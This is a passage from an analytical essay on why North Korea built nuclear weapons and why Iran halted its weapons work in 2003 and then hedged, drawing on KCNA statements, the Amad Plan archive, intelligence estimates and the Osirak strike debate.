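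In a further statement on 9 June, KCNA openly used the words "nuclear deterrent force". It said North Korea would have "no option" but to build one if the United States kept threatening it, and that it was willing to settle American concerns if the threats stopped. KCNA also gave an economic reason, saying a nuclear force would let the country cut its conventional forces and move labor and money into the civilian economy.

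By the summer, the failure to find weapons in Iraq had given North Korea a new argument. On 29 July KCNA said that American intelligence on Iraq had proved "totally false" and that Washington was using the same method against North Korea by alleging that it had an enrichment program. This was the first of these statements to treat the invasion as based on false intelligence. In the spring, North Korean writers had said that Iraq suffered because it disarmed, without saying whether the charges against it were true. The comparison with Iraq was misleading, because North Korea showed Hecker a large hall of modern centrifuges in November 2010, so the suspicions it had dismissed were probably at least partly right.

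### What it told Americans in private

Kelly met North Korean diplomats again in Beijing in late April 2003, with China as host. Kerr's Arms Control Association article, *North Korea Ups the Ante in Nuclear Standoff*, pieces together what they said from officials' later remarks. The North Koreans said they had nuclear weapons and might transfer them to others or "display" them. According to Colin Powell, they also said they had reprocessed all the fuel rods, but South Korea's UN ambassador understood them to have said they had nearly finished.

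North Korea also offered to give up both nuclear programs and stop exporting missiles. In return, according to the South Korean ambassador, it wanted fuel oil, two power reactors, normal relations and an assurance of non-aggression. The Agreed Framework had already promised the first three, along with a narrower assurance about nuclear weapons. Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, called the proposal "blackmail," and the United States did not test the offer.

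The offer is hard to reconcile with the statement of 6 April, because a government that believed no promise could protect it would have had little reason to ask for one less than three weeks later. The public statement may have been bluster for the Security Council, or the private offer may have been a way to gain time while the reprocessing plant ran. South Korea's president, Roh Moo-hyun, took the first view. He called the public talk of a deterrent "a card they have put down on the table" and thought North Korea would very likely disarm in exchange for security guarantees and help in opening its economy.

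The visit by Hecker's delegation adds little evidence about why North Korea built the bomb. His hosts wanted him to report that they had a deterrent, and the vice foreign minister's remark about ambiguity, quoted earlier, shows that they were thinking about how Washington would react to what Hecker saw. Nobody outside the country knows whether Kim Jong Il discussed Iraq with his generals, or what he said if he did.

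### Cause, hardening or excuse

The invasion came too late to have started North Korea's drive for a bomb, but the approach of war could have. North Korea's letter withdrawing from the NPT cited the "axis of evil" speech and the American policy of preemptive attack, and Iraq was clearly its first target. Aidan Foster-Carter, a British specialist on North Korea, told RFE/RL that it was "only too predictable" that such a government would decide it needed a bomb to spare Kim Jong Il Saddam's fate.

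This explanation fits the months from October 2002 to January 2003, but so do others. The cutoff of fuel oil was the immediate provocation. American officials could already describe a secret enrichment effort in October 2002, so it had probably begun before Bush's speech in January of that year. North Korea may also have seen an opportunity, because the United States was massing forces in the Gulf and would have struggled to fight a second war. In that case, Iraq mattered because it distracted the United States, and North Korea need not have learned anything from Saddam's fate.

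North Korea had a long history of conflict with the United States, so its leaders also had less to learn from one more case. Suppose, for illustration, that Kim Jong Il already put the chance of an attack on a disarmed North Korea at 30 percent, as firmly as if he had seen six attacks in 20 similar cases. Adding Iraq would have made it seven in 21, or 33 percent. The hypothetical government in the earlier table starts to build the bomb when it puts that chance at 15.8 percent, so a leader with these beliefs would have built it both before and after the invasion, though the invasion could have made him more certain of his choice.

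That supports the second explanation, in which Iraq hardened a policy already in place. The hardening should be clearest in North Korea's attitude to inspectors, since its officials raised inspections in nearly every statement that spring. North Korea had accepted a monitored freeze in 1994, but after the invasion its officials said that inspection leads to war. Yet in September 2005, in talks with the United States and four other countries, it agreed in principle to abandon its nuclear weapons and return to IAEA safeguards. In 2007, after its first test, it let IAEA inspectors back into Yongbyon to monitor another shutdown. North Korea may have learned from Iraq to admit inspectors only once it had a bomb, or it may have learned to distrust inspections but been willing to accept them when offered enough in return.

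There is less evidence that the war made North Korea work faster. If its own account is true, North Korea had the plutonium by the summer of 2003, yet it waited more than three years to test a bomb. Engineers may have needed some of that time, since the explosion was weak. The test also followed a new dispute over American financial measures that froze North Korean money in a Macau bank from September 2005.

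The third explanation is that Iraq served as a justification. North Korea used the war to suit whatever argument it was making. In April, when it wanted the Security Council to stay out, it cited Iraq as proof that UN involvement leads to invasion. In July, when it wanted to discredit the enrichment charge, it cited Iraq as proof that American intelligence was false. The domestic press used the war to praise the military-first policy. But officials may also have been sincere, because they had feared an American attack since the 1950s.

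The second explanation fits the record best, provided the war hardened North Korea's position only modestly. North Korea would probably have gone back to making plutonium in 2003 even if the United States had never invaded Iraq, because it had already done nearly everything required. The war made American promises less reassuring to North Korea's leaders, and it gave officials who opposed a deal a vivid example to cite. It is not known whether those officials won an argument they would otherwise have lost.

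### Why the United States did not attack

In the spring of 2003, North Korea had at most one or two untested nuclear devices, and nobody outside the country knew whether it could deliver them. That is a reason to doubt the conclusion many people have drawn from the contrast with Iraq, that the bomb saved North Korea from invasion.

North Korea was also protected by artillery that could reach American forces in South Korea and Seoul, a city of about ten million people some 50 kilometers from the border. Foster-Carter said that the North Koreans "could flatten Seoul before going down themselves," killing perhaps hundreds of thousands of people, and that the military option "ought to be unthinkable." "Flatten" may overstate what artillery could do to so large a city, but a fraction of that death toll would have deterred most presidents.

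The events of 1994 support this view. The Clinton administration planned a strike on Yongbyon but negotiated the freeze instead. North Korea had enough plutonium for at most one or two bombs at the time, and its artillery was the more certain threat.

Diplomatic opposition also made a U.S. attack on North Korea harder. China, which had a defense treaty with North Korea, opposed even a critical statement by the Security Council in April 2003, and in May it joined Russia in calling the use of force unacceptable. The United States would have needed South Korea's support for any war on the peninsula, but President Roh Moo-hyun wanted to negotiate. In May, he and Bush committed to eliminating the North's nuclear weapons "through peaceful means."

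Finally, the war in Iraq had taken up much of the American military. KCNA counted 300,000 troops and six aircraft carriers there. It also complained about another carrier and some stealth aircraft that the Pentagon kept near Korea, but those forces could have supported only an air strike, not an invasion. The occupation of Iraq kept American troops busy for years after Baghdad fell.

Suppose that North Korea's artillery holds the chance of attack to 5 percent whether or not the country is building a bomb, and that it is certain to be caught if it builds one. In the inequality used earlier, q_build and q_abstain are then both 0.05, so the penalty for building is zero and the government builds for any benefit at all. The finished weapon adds little protection in this example, since it lowers the risk of attack only from 5 percent to the 2 percent assumed for an armed state.

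A government without a strong conventional deterrent could not safely copy North Korea. Libya in 2003 had nothing comparable to the artillery aimed at Seoul, and a discovered program would have exposed it to attack for years before it produced a bomb. Rodong Sinmun's article of 3 April, which praised fifty years of conventional strength, was more accurate on this point than the later claim that only nuclear weapons had kept the Americans away.

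The claim that nuclear weapons protect North Korea from attack has become more plausible as its arsenal has grown. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, gives an estimate of 60 to 100 weapons as of July 2026, with enough new material each year for another 7 to 18. An attacker can no longer hope to find and destroy them all. But North Korea still has its older protections, and it gained another when it signed a strategic partnership treaty with Russia. Lim Jae-cheon, a Korea University professor interviewed by the South Korean outlet iNews24 in March 2026, pointed to the likely damage to South Korea and Japan, the South Korean government's opposition, and the prospect of Russian and Chinese support for the North. Since North Korea has never had nuclear weapons without these other deterrents, its survival cannot show whether the weapons alone would prevent an attack.

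### From the nuclear law of 2022 to the strikes on Iran

North Korea first wrote its nuclear status into law in 2013. In September 2022 parliament replaced that law with a broader one, which Kim Jong Un said was meant to draw an "irretrievable line" against bargaining, according to *New North Korea law outlines nuclear arms use, including preemptive strikes*. Panda (2022), in *North Korea’s New Nuclear Law Drives Nail in the Coffin of Denuclearization*, judged that it left the basic strategy intact but widened the circumstances in which North Korea might use the weapons. One clause, quoted by TRT World, requires an immediate and automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the nuclear command system. In 2023 parliament added the nuclear policy to the constitution, as DW's *North Korea enshrines nuclear weapons in constitution* (2023) reports.

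After the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, North Korea issued a fairly routine condemnation. It reacted more strongly after the United States and Israel began a wider war on Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader. According to 38 North's *North Korea Steps Up Anti-US Rhetoric in Initial Response to Strikes* (2026), the second response was a more authoritative type of statement and denounced the "hegemonic and rogue nature" of the United States. But the Foreign Ministry also called the American operation "within the range of expectations," according to Reuters' *North Korea says Israeli attacks and US military operation against Iran* (2026).

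Kim drew the lesson himself in a speech to parliament on 23 March. In the translation given by The New Arab's *Kim Jong Un uses US 'aggression' against Iran* (2026), he said that "today's reality" showed North Korea had been right to reject its enemies' "sweet talk" and keep its arsenal permanently. He called the country's nuclear status irreversible and claimed that the weapons had deterred war and freed resources for the economy. KCNA had made the same argument in June 2003, before North Korea had much of an arsenal.

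His government had said much the same before the war began. *North Korea Seeks Nuclear Recognition for U.S. Talks* (Davenport, 2026) reports that Kim called the country's nuclear status "permanently fixed" at the party congress that ended on 26 February, two days before the first strikes. The congress also declared that the weak fall victim to aggression and that only nuclear weapons could stop it. It could have been responding to the 2025 strikes or to the American raid that captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, but not to the war that Kim cited in March. The latest expansion also began before that war. Davenport notes that on 2 March the head of the IAEA described a new building at Yongbyon, similar in size to a known enrichment plant, whose exterior was already complete.

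The constitution, which parliament amended in the same March session, is a harder case. South Korea released the text in May. North Korea put it online on 11 November, according to *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026). Article 89 gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and lets him delegate their use to the nuclear command organization. Andrei Lankov, a historian at Kookmin University in Seoul, told the press that "Iran was the wake-up call," because the strikes had killed much of the Iranian leadership at once. A ruler who fears the same fate has reason to make sure his officers can retaliate without him.

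Analysts disagree about how much changed. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) treats delegation as new and links it to South Korean plans to strike the leadership and to North Korea's effort to disperse its weapons. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) calls it highly probable that the article only publicized existing plans, since the 2022 law already covered an attack on the leadership. Some news reports presented the automatic-strike clause as a reaction to Iran, although it dates from the 2022 law. Lankov himself allowed that the policy might be old and only the emphasis new. What happened in Iran may well have persuaded Kim to publicize or rehearse the arrangement, but the text is weak evidence that it persuaded him to adopt the policy.

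Survival alone does not easily explain the size of North Korea's arsenal. Han argues that the country now wants to coerce its neighbors and, if necessary, fight a regional nuclear war. It has practiced tactical nuclear strikes on South Korean ports and airfields. But a government worried about losing its weapons and leaders to a surprise attack would also want more weapons in more places, so outsiders have difficulty telling the two motives apart.

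Since 2003, North Korea has changed its terms for a deal much more than its account of American intentions. In Beijing it offered to give up both nuclear programs for fuel, reactors, recognition and a promise of non-aggression. The Standard's *Kim Jong Un says North Koreas nuclear status is irreversible threatens South* reports that in March 2026 Kim rejected any exchange of disarmament for economic benefits or security guarantees. He remains willing to talk to the United States if it accepts North Korea as a nuclear state. WRVO's *Kim vows to 'irreversibly' cement North Korea's nuclear status* (2026) cites experts who think the war on Iran may have led him to demand even more, but he had already made acceptance as a nuclear state a condition in February.

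## Why Iran stopped its weapons work in 2003 but kept the option

In late 2003 Iran's leaders stopped an organized effort to build nuclear weapons, but they kept most of the scientists and records, as well as the enrichment program that could one day supply the material. Libya, by contrast, handed over its nuclear equipment, and North Korea built a bomb. Iran stopped its weapons effort within months of the fall of Baghdad, which had removed its worst enemy, Saddam Hussein. Inspectors were also examining Iran's secret enrichment sites at the time.

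### The Amad Plan

Iran's interest in a bomb grew out of its war with Iraq. *Behind Iran's nuclear weapons "halt"* (Goodman and Bowen, 2008) says that Iraq's nuclear program and use of chemical weapons led Iran to restart its own nuclear weapons program in the mid-1980s. In 1987 Iranian officials contacted A. Q. Khan, who sold them centrifuge designs. Around the end of the 1990s the government decided to manufacture nuclear weapons, an effort that became known as the Amad Plan.

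Most of the detail about the plan comes from an archive that Israeli agents took from a Tehran warehouse and that Israel revealed in April 2018. They took about 55,000 pages and as many computer files, which Israeli officials think is a fifth of the full archive. In *The Iran Nuclear Archive*, Arnold, Bunn and colleagues (2019) describe a briefing on the material that Israeli intelligence gave their group from Harvard's Belfer Center. Nobody in the group read Farsi or was an expert in authenticating documents, and the Israelis chose what to show them. The group still found the archive convincing because it was so detailed and matched what was already public. Iran denies that it is genuine.

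According to these documents, Iran planned to make five 10-kiloton weapons and carry out an underground test. A committee approved the plan. The document does not list the committee's members, but at the time they included President Mohammad Khatami, Defense Minister Ali Shamkhani and Hassan Rouhani, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council. Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, reportedly knew of the plan.

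By 2003 Iranian engineers had settled on a weapon design with help from more than a dozen foreign experts. They had dug a tunnel at the Parchin military complex, where they meant to cast and machine uranium parts, and were looking for a test site. They practiced with tungsten, because uranium would have left traces that inspectors could detect.

Iran did not have the uranium for a bomb, and hardly any of its centrifuges were running in 2003. One document included a budget for buying highly enriched uranium abroad, but the Belfer group saw nothing that identified the intended seller.

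### What stopped and what continued

In August and September 2003, the officials in charge of warhead work met eight times to reorganize it, on new instructions from the defense minister. Albright, Heinonen and Stricker (2018), in *Breaking Up and Reorienting Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program*, quote from the minutes. The officials divided their projects into "overt" and "covert" work. Research they could pass off as civilian or ordinary military science would move to universities and institutes. Neutron research for the bomb's trigger would stay secret because, as one of them said, "we have no explanation for them." They postponed any work that would leave radioactive traces. Inspectors had recently found particles of highly enriched uranium at several Iranian sites, including a workshop where Iran had tried to hide the evidence under new tiles and fresh paint.

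In late 2003, senior officials issued what the IAEA later called a "halt order." Iran never installed the equipment meant for the Parchin tunnel. But some research continued, and Israeli officials estimate that about 70 percent of the Amad Plan's staff later moved to a defense research organization under Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the plan.

The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) describes a similar break. The agency concluded that Iran had an organization suited to coordinating work on a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and that its later work was not part of a coordinated effort. This included computer modeling of a nuclear device between 2005 and 2009, which the agency called "incomplete and fragmented." The agency had no credible indications of weapons-related work after 2009. The Belfer group thinks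 the agency underestimated both how far Iran had come by 2003 and how well Iran coordinated the research that followed.

American intelligence agencies had reached their own conclusion in November 2007, in a formal joint judgment called a National Intelligence Estimate. *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013), a study that the CIA commissioned, describes how they wrote the estimate and reprints its main findings. The agencies stated their level of confidence in each finding.

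| Judgment in the 2007 estimate | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Until fall 2003, Iranian military bodies worked under government direction to develop nuclear weapons | High |
| Iran halted its nuclear weapons program in fall 2003 | High |
| The halt covered the entire program | Moderate, according to the Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council |
| Iran halted mainly because of international scrutiny and pressure after the exposure of its secret nuclear work | High |
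| Iran had not restarted the program by mid-2007 | Moderate |
| Iran was at least keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons | Moderate to high |

A footnote defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and secret uranium work. The definition excluded Iran's declared enrichment, which it suspended in October 2003 and resumed in January 2006. Many readers missed this exclusion, even though how soon Iran could have a bomb depended more on its supply of enriched uranium than on weapon design.

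Albright and his coauthors say the agencies were wrong, because Iran never fully stopped. They cite a document from the 2003 reorganization that says the covert work was meant to complete the existing timetable for building weapons. The document is good evidence of what the planners wanted that September, but not of what they did afterward, and the archive mostly ends in the mid-2000s. Iran appears to have stopped preparing to manufacture weapons but continued some of the research. Goodman and Bowen had already proposed "suspension" as a better word than "halt" in 2008.

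### Whether there was a program to stop

The investigative journalist Gareth Porter doubts that Iran ever had a government-run weapons program. He argues that American analysts assumed Iran had a weapons program and demanded proof that it didn't, the same mistake they had made about Iraq.

In the early 1990s, an Iranian research center with military ties alarmed the analysts by sending telexes to order equipment useful for enrichment. Iran later showed the IAEA that a professor had bought the equipment for university departments, and inspectors found it in use there. A 2005 estimate concluded with high confidence that Iran was determined to build nuclear weapons. It relied heavily on documents said to come from a stolen laptop. Porter reports that the documents reached German intelligence through a member of the Mujahedeen-e-Khalq, an armed Iranian opposition group, and that senior German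 officials considered him a doubtful source. Porter also found technical errors in the documents that he thinks no real weapons team would have made.

The 2007 estimate added intercepted conversations in which Iranian officers discussed the end of the work. American officials told reporters a good deal about how they had obtained this material but almost nothing about its contents. In *Ex-Envoy's Account Clarifies Iran's 2003 Nuclear Decision* (Inter Press Service, 2013), Porter offered another explanation, that research centers with military ties had started their own projects without the government's approval and Rouhani shut them down when he found out.

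Porter made this case before the archive became public. If the archive is genuine, he was wrong about the main point, because a committee of senior officials approved the plan and gave it a budget. Israel had an obvious interest in convincing people of this, but it gave full copies to the IAEA and to the American, British and French governments, which could check them against their own information.

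The IAEA's evidence from before 2018 is mixed. Satellite pictures supported reports that Iran had installed a large explosives chamber at Parchin in 2000, and soil and dust samples did not support Iran's claim that the building had stored chemicals. Inspectors also confirmed that two workshops named in the laptop documents existed. But they judged that a uranium process described in those documents was technically flawed and worse than what Iran already had in its declared program, a finding close to Porter's complaint. Iran probably had an organized weapons program, though American analysts expressed more certainty in their early estimates than their evidence justified.

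The Iraq failure also affected the 2007 estimate. The agencies had tightened their rules on sources. When new intelligence arrived that spring, they reopened a draft that had repeated the 2005 conclusion. President Bush later wondered whether the agencies had underestimated Iran because they were trying so hard not to repeat their mistake on Iraq.

### Fear of the troops next door

The order of events in 2003 rules out some versions of the explanations for the halt.

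| Date in 2003 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | IAEA director Mohamed ElBaradei visits the enrichment site at Natanz |
| 20 March to 9 April | The United States and its allies invade Iraq and take Baghdad |
| June | The IAEA reports that Iran failed to declare nuclear material and facilities |
| August and September | Iranian weapons officials meet to split up the warhead work |
| September | The IAEA's board gives Iran until the end of October to correct its failures |
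| 2 October | David Kay reports that searchers have found no weapons stocks in Iraq |
| Early October | Rouhani takes charge of nuclear policy |
| 21 October | Iran agrees with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment and accept wider inspections |
| Late 2003 | Iran issues the halt order |

Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, thought Saddam's fate had convinced Iran's leaders that they had to be careful. He dated the halt to February 2003, before the invasion, but the agencies' later date fits his argument better. By that summer American troops occupied Iraq and Afghanistan, on either side of Iran, and Washington had justified the Iraq war as necessary to remove weapons of mass destruction.

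The best Iranian evidence is a speech by Rouhani that a Tehran journal published in September 2005. In *Beyond the Challenges Facing Iran and IAEA Concerning the Nuclear Dossier*, Rouhani (2005) recalled that the Americans had put Iran aside while they prepared to attack Iraq and returned to it once they had won. "It was then that we felt a threat," he said. He believed Washington wanted to take Iran to the UN Security Council to prepare for sanctions "or even military operations," and he described the United States as at the height of its pride. But Rouhani was explaining why Iran became more open about enrichment. In the same speech he denied that Iran had ever wanted a bomb, so he could not say why it stopped building one.

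FDD (2019), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group that takes a hard line on Iran, describes the archive's minutes and says Iran cut back partly because it feared an American invasion. The lines from the warhead committee that Albright and his coauthors published deal with cover stories, spies and radioactive traces, and do not mention American troops. Fear of an attack may well have prompted the minister's instructions, but these officials were discussing how to avoid being caught.

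Fear could also have made Iran hurry, as the Belfer group points out, but Iran was poorly placed to do so because it had neither North Korea's stored plutonium nor its artillery. It had a warhead design but no fissile material, and it would have needed years to enrich uranium at sites that inspectors were now visiting.

### Exposure and the diplomacy that followed

American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran stopped mainly because of "increasing international scrutiny and pressure" after its secret work was exposed. But they had put less effort into this question than their confidence suggests. Thomas Fingar, who oversaw the estimate, told Porter that the new intelligence should have prompted a fresh look at Iran's motives, but his analysts ran out of time. He had expected them to examine questions such as "Was it related to Saddam?"

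Exposure created a problem for Iran. Rouhani said that after the IAEA's September resolution, Iran's leaders saw that a full account of their past work might get the country referred to the Security Council, and that an incomplete one would do so too, because it would violate the resolution. Saddam had faced much the same dilemma in the 1990s. Iran's leaders also learned how little they had hidden. China and Russia had told the IAEA about their sales to Iran, and the agency had obtained a student's dissertation that described a secret test. In September it discovered that Iranian scientists had irradiated bismuth, which produces a substance used in some bomb triggers.

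At the meeting in October, the European foreign ministers promised that if Iran gave a complete account, they would resist American pressure to refer it to the Security Council. They kept that promise in November. They could also offer trade, since the European Union and Iran had exchanged about $15 billion in goods in 2001. Japan made investment in an Iranian oil field conditional on wider inspections, and Russia announced a year's delay to the power reactor it was building at Bushehr.

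Iran's weapons work did not stop when an exile group revealed the Natanz site in August 2002. Albright and his coauthors say the Amad Plan was most active in 2002 and 2003, so it continued at full strength for about another year. Officials reorganized it only after inspectors had begun taking samples and the United States had defeated Iraq. Rouhani said Iran's leaders had decided to sign the inspection agreement and suspend part of their nuclear work even if the Europeans offered nothing. The European offer therefore made the decision easier to carry out, but probably did not cause it.

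### The end of the Iraqi threat

Iran may have stopped because it no longer needed a bomb to deter Saddam. François Nicoullaud, France's ambassador in Tehran when the work stopped, names this as one of two strong reasons for the halt in *Rouhani and the Iranian Bomb* (2013). The other is the risk of discovery by inspectors.

In Outlook India's *No Uncle Sam, But Saddam!*, the writer Dilip Hiro gives more importance to Iran's fear of Saddam. He argues that Saddam's overthrow alone did not reassure Iran's leaders, because they feared that his weapons might still be somewhere in Iraq. By his account, they relaxed only when Kay reported on 2 October that the searchers had found no stocks, and they reached an agreement with the Europeans nineteen days later.

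The archive's dates contradict this version, because the weapons officials had begun breaking up the program in August. Saddam's overthrow in April could still have influenced them. But if Iraq had been the only reason for the program, its leaders would have had no need to save the records, keep the team together and continue research in secret. They also had a new reason to want a deterrent, since the United States, a much stronger enemy, had replaced Saddam next door. His fall probably made it easier to put off building a bomb without eliminating every reason to want one.

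### Rouhani's takeover

Nicoullaud believes Rouhani was the main figure behind the halt. Shortly after the October agreement, a senior Iranian told him that Rouhani had ordered every civilian and military agency to report its nuclear activities and was struggling to find out what they had been doing. A few weeks later, a friend of Rouhani's complained that researchers were resisting orders to drop projects they had worked on for years. Nicoullaud mentioned that a European country had once eased a similar shutdown by giving its scientists time and money to archive their results. The friend later told him the advice had worked. Neither Iranian admitted that the work concerned weapons, but the IAEA later reported that staff had stayed on to document their projects.

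Other evidence also suggests a struggle inside the government. In late October Khamenei said publicly that Iran opposed weapons of mass destruction in any form, and one of his advisers told an American reporter that Khamenei was making researchers admit that Islam forbade such weapons.

Rouhani's takeover explains how the government enforced the halt better than it explains why the government wanted one. The meetings to break up the warhead work began at least a month before he took charge, and the instructions came from the defense minister. Rouhani's council had been discussing the crisis since the summer, so he may have had influence earlier. The archive suggests that he sat on the committee that had approved the program. If so, he already knew about the work, and the scientists had official approval for it. He took over because other senior leaders already thought that Iran was in danger.

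### How much the invasion contributed

Iran halted its weapons work after Baghdad fell, so the invasion could have prompted the decision, unlike Libya's first approach, which came earlier. The private evidence is thinner. Rouhani's speech shows that the American victory frightened Iran's leaders, and the minutes show that weapons officials worried about inspectors. Both concerns probably contributed to the halt, because inspectors could have found evidence that the United States could use to justify another war.

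Later events help to separate the effect of the invasion threat from that of diplomatic pressure. By January 2006 the American army was fighting an insurgency in Iraq, and Iran had a more combative president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad. Iran resumed enrichment at Natanz and then accepted the referral to the Security Council that it had tried hard to avoid in 2003. The Council imposed sanctions in December. Diplomatic pressure had therefore not been enough to keep enrichment suspended once the threat of invasion faded. Yet neither the IAEA nor the American agencies found that Iran had restarted an organized weapons program. The NPT allowed Iran to enrich uranium openly if it accepted safeguards, but the discovery of a warhead program would have been disastrous.

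Iran most likely stopped because exposure made the weapons program dangerous to continue and the invasion made that danger look urgent. Iran might have stopped without the war, but little in its response to the first year of exposure suggests it would have done so in 2003.

### Hedging

Iran's policy after 2003 fits the pattern of hedging, which Bowen and Moran (2015) describe in *Living with nuclear hedging* as "nuclear latency with intent." Latency is the technical ability to build a weapon, which many countries with advanced nuclear industries have without any interest in a bomb. Bowen and Moran quote the political scientist Ariel Levite, who puts a hedger a few weeks to a few years away from a bomb.

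A state that hedges hopes to get some of a bomb's benefits without the danger of building one. *Iran's Nuclear Tightrope Between Power and Peril* (Brewer, 2026) explains that a government close to having a weapon can threaten, openly or implicitly, to finish it. Other states may then hesitate to attack, or may offer something in return for restraint. CIRIS's *Why Iran is Choosing Nuclear Hedging* presents hedging as a way to avoid the fates of both Iraq and Libya. Iran would have no weapons program to provoke an invasion, but it could produce a bomb if Western governments intervened as they did against Gaddafi.

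Hedging adds a third choice to the inequality used earlier. Take the case in which a mistaken strike has made abstaining riskier, so that the chance of attack is 20 percent for a state that abstains and 30.8 percent for one that builds. An attack costs 100 and building brings benefits of 15. Suppose that hedging brings 10, mostly in bargaining power, and that a hedger is no more likely to be attacked than a state that abstains. The expected results are then:

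- Abstaining: 0 − 20 = −20
- Building: 15 − 30.8 = −15.8
- Hedging: 10 − 20 = −10

A government that would otherwise build a bomb now hedges, but it goes back to building if the chance of attack on a hedger rises above 25.8 percent. Hedging therefore depends on whether the opponent will treat a state that could build a bomb differently from one that is already doing so.

The 2007 estimate suggested that the United States would do so. Goodman and Bowen thought the estimate had removed any grounds for military action for the foreseeable future. Ahmadinejad called it a "great victory," and Bush complained that support for new sanctions had faded. Iran kept its centrifuges running throughout.

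It is harder to show that Iran's leaders took the idea of hedging from Iraq. Paul Pillar, a senior American analyst of the region, thought Iran was already hedging in 2001, in which case it would have learned nothing new from the invasion. The archive suggests that Iran was preparing to build weapons then and turned to hedging in 2003. But when Rouhani explained the policy, he talked about Pakistan and Brazil. He said the world had not wanted Pakistan to have a bomb or Brazil to enrich uranium, but had learned to work with both once they succeeded. He said Iran had done neither and was "standing at the threshold." He considered this a weak position and wanted time to finish the enrichment program.

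Iranians also disagreed about how close to a bomb they should get. Nasser Hadian, a political scientist at Tehran University, wrote in late 2003 that some officials wanted only the ability to make reactor fuel, while others wanted everything needed for a weapon. Khamenei sometimes played down the bomb's value. According to the Washington Institute, he remarked that Afghan fighters had beaten the Soviet Union despite its nuclear weapons.

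### From the 2015 deal to the spring of 2025

Iran kept adding centrifuges and had installed about 19,000 by April 2015, far more than its civilian reactors required. But before an interim agreement in November 2013, it kept its stock of enriched uranium below the limit at which Israel had threatened to act. Bowen and Moran see this caution as a sign of hedging.

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran agreed to limit enrichment to 3.67 percent and its stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms for 15 years, and to accept closer inspections, in return for relief from sanctions. The negotiators meant to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Bowen and Moran warned during the talks that any such deal would give some legitimacy to hedging, because Iran would keep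 an enrichment program that the Security Council had ordered it to suspend.

Israeli officials say that in 2015 and 2016, as the nuclear deal took shape, Iran collected and indexed the records of its old weapons work. This preserved the option of resuming the work, but it also left the evidence in one place, where Israel stole it. In May 2018, eight days after Israel revealed the archive, President Trump withdrew from the agreement and began restoring sanctions.

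Iran was better placed than Gaddafi to respond to a broken promise because it had kept its centrifuges and engineers. It stayed within the limits for about a year, then exceeded them step by step. In April 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 percent, which leaves little further work to reach weapons grade. The Washington Institute later estimated that Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one device in about a week. Turning the material into a usable weapon would have taken longer.

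*Iran's Nuclear Hedging Strategy* (Eisenstadt, 2022) credited the policy with bringing Iran to this point without a war with the United States or Israel. Iranian officials began to speak more openly about the policy. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Ali Akbar Salehi, the former head of Iran's atomic agency, said in February 2024 that the country had passed "all the thresholds of nuclear science and security."

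This did not protect Iran from attack. Israel struck targets inside the country in April and October 2024, after Iranian missile attacks on Israel. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) finds that Iran became less secure from 2023 to 2025 as its nuclear capability grew. The growing capability may not have caused this, because Israel was weakening Iran's allies and air defenses over the same period. But it had failed to make up for those losses, and Iran's leaders now had stronger reasons both to want a bomb and to fear being caught making one.

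American intelligence agencies had said for years that Iran was not doing the main work needed to build a nuclear weapon. In July 2024 they dropped that statement and reported that Iran had taken steps that would put it in a better position to make one. On 25 March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that Iran was still not building a nuclear weapon and that Khamenei had not reauthorized the program he suspended in 2003. She added that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was larger than any state without nuclear weapons had ever held. In their written assessment, the agencies said that pressure on Khamenei to reauthorize the program had probably grown, and that Iranians who favored a bomb had become bolder in saying so.

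## Do strikes make programs larger and harder to find?

When Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, American intelligence agencies had recently reported that Iran was not building a weapon. Supporters of the attack thought it would keep Iran from building one, and critics thought it would persuade Iran's leaders to start. Both sides cited Iraq, whose reactor Israel had bombed in 1981.

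A strike may reduce a state's ability to build a nuclear weapon by destroying plants, equipment or material, while also making its leaders more determined to have one. The same strike may leave outsiders knowing less about the program, if the government shuts out inspectors or moves the work into hiding. Destroying equipment does not necessarily delay a weapon, because the government can make up for the loss by trying harder.

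### What the Osirak reactor could have made

Iraq first asked France for a reactor that would have produced enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. France refused, but in 1975 agreed to supply Osirak, a large research reactor of a type that makes plutonium inefficiently. Saddam, then vice president, still called the purchase the first real step toward an Arab atomic weapon. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes, before it had started up.

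Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) collects estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made if Iraq had evaded inspection. The last column below assumes 5 kilograms per bomb, which is enough only for an advanced design.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to reach 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Jeremy Tamsett, a defender of the raid | 25 kg | 10 weeks |
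| Israel | 8 kg | 7½ months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq, in 1979 | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| CIA, in 1983 | 1 kg | 5 years |

The Congressional Research Service was even more skeptical. It thought Iraq would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb.

Iraq would also have had to produce plutonium in front of French technicians, who were always at the site, and IAEA inspectors, who would have come every two to four weeks. To get enough for one weapon, workers would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. The reactor would have used more fuel than research required, and France could have stopped supplying the fuel.

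Some facts support Israel's suspicion. Iraq kept IAEA inspectors out for several months after an Iranian air raid in 1980, and in 1980 and 1981 it bought far more natural uranium than it had any obvious use for. Two Iraqi scientists later disagreed about whether cheating was possible. Imad Khadduri called the idea "delusional," while Khidhir Hamza coauthored an article in 1998 saying that Iraq had expected to remove uranium between inspections. Inspectors missed most of Iraq's later nuclear work, but that work took place at undeclared sites without hundreds of foreigners present.

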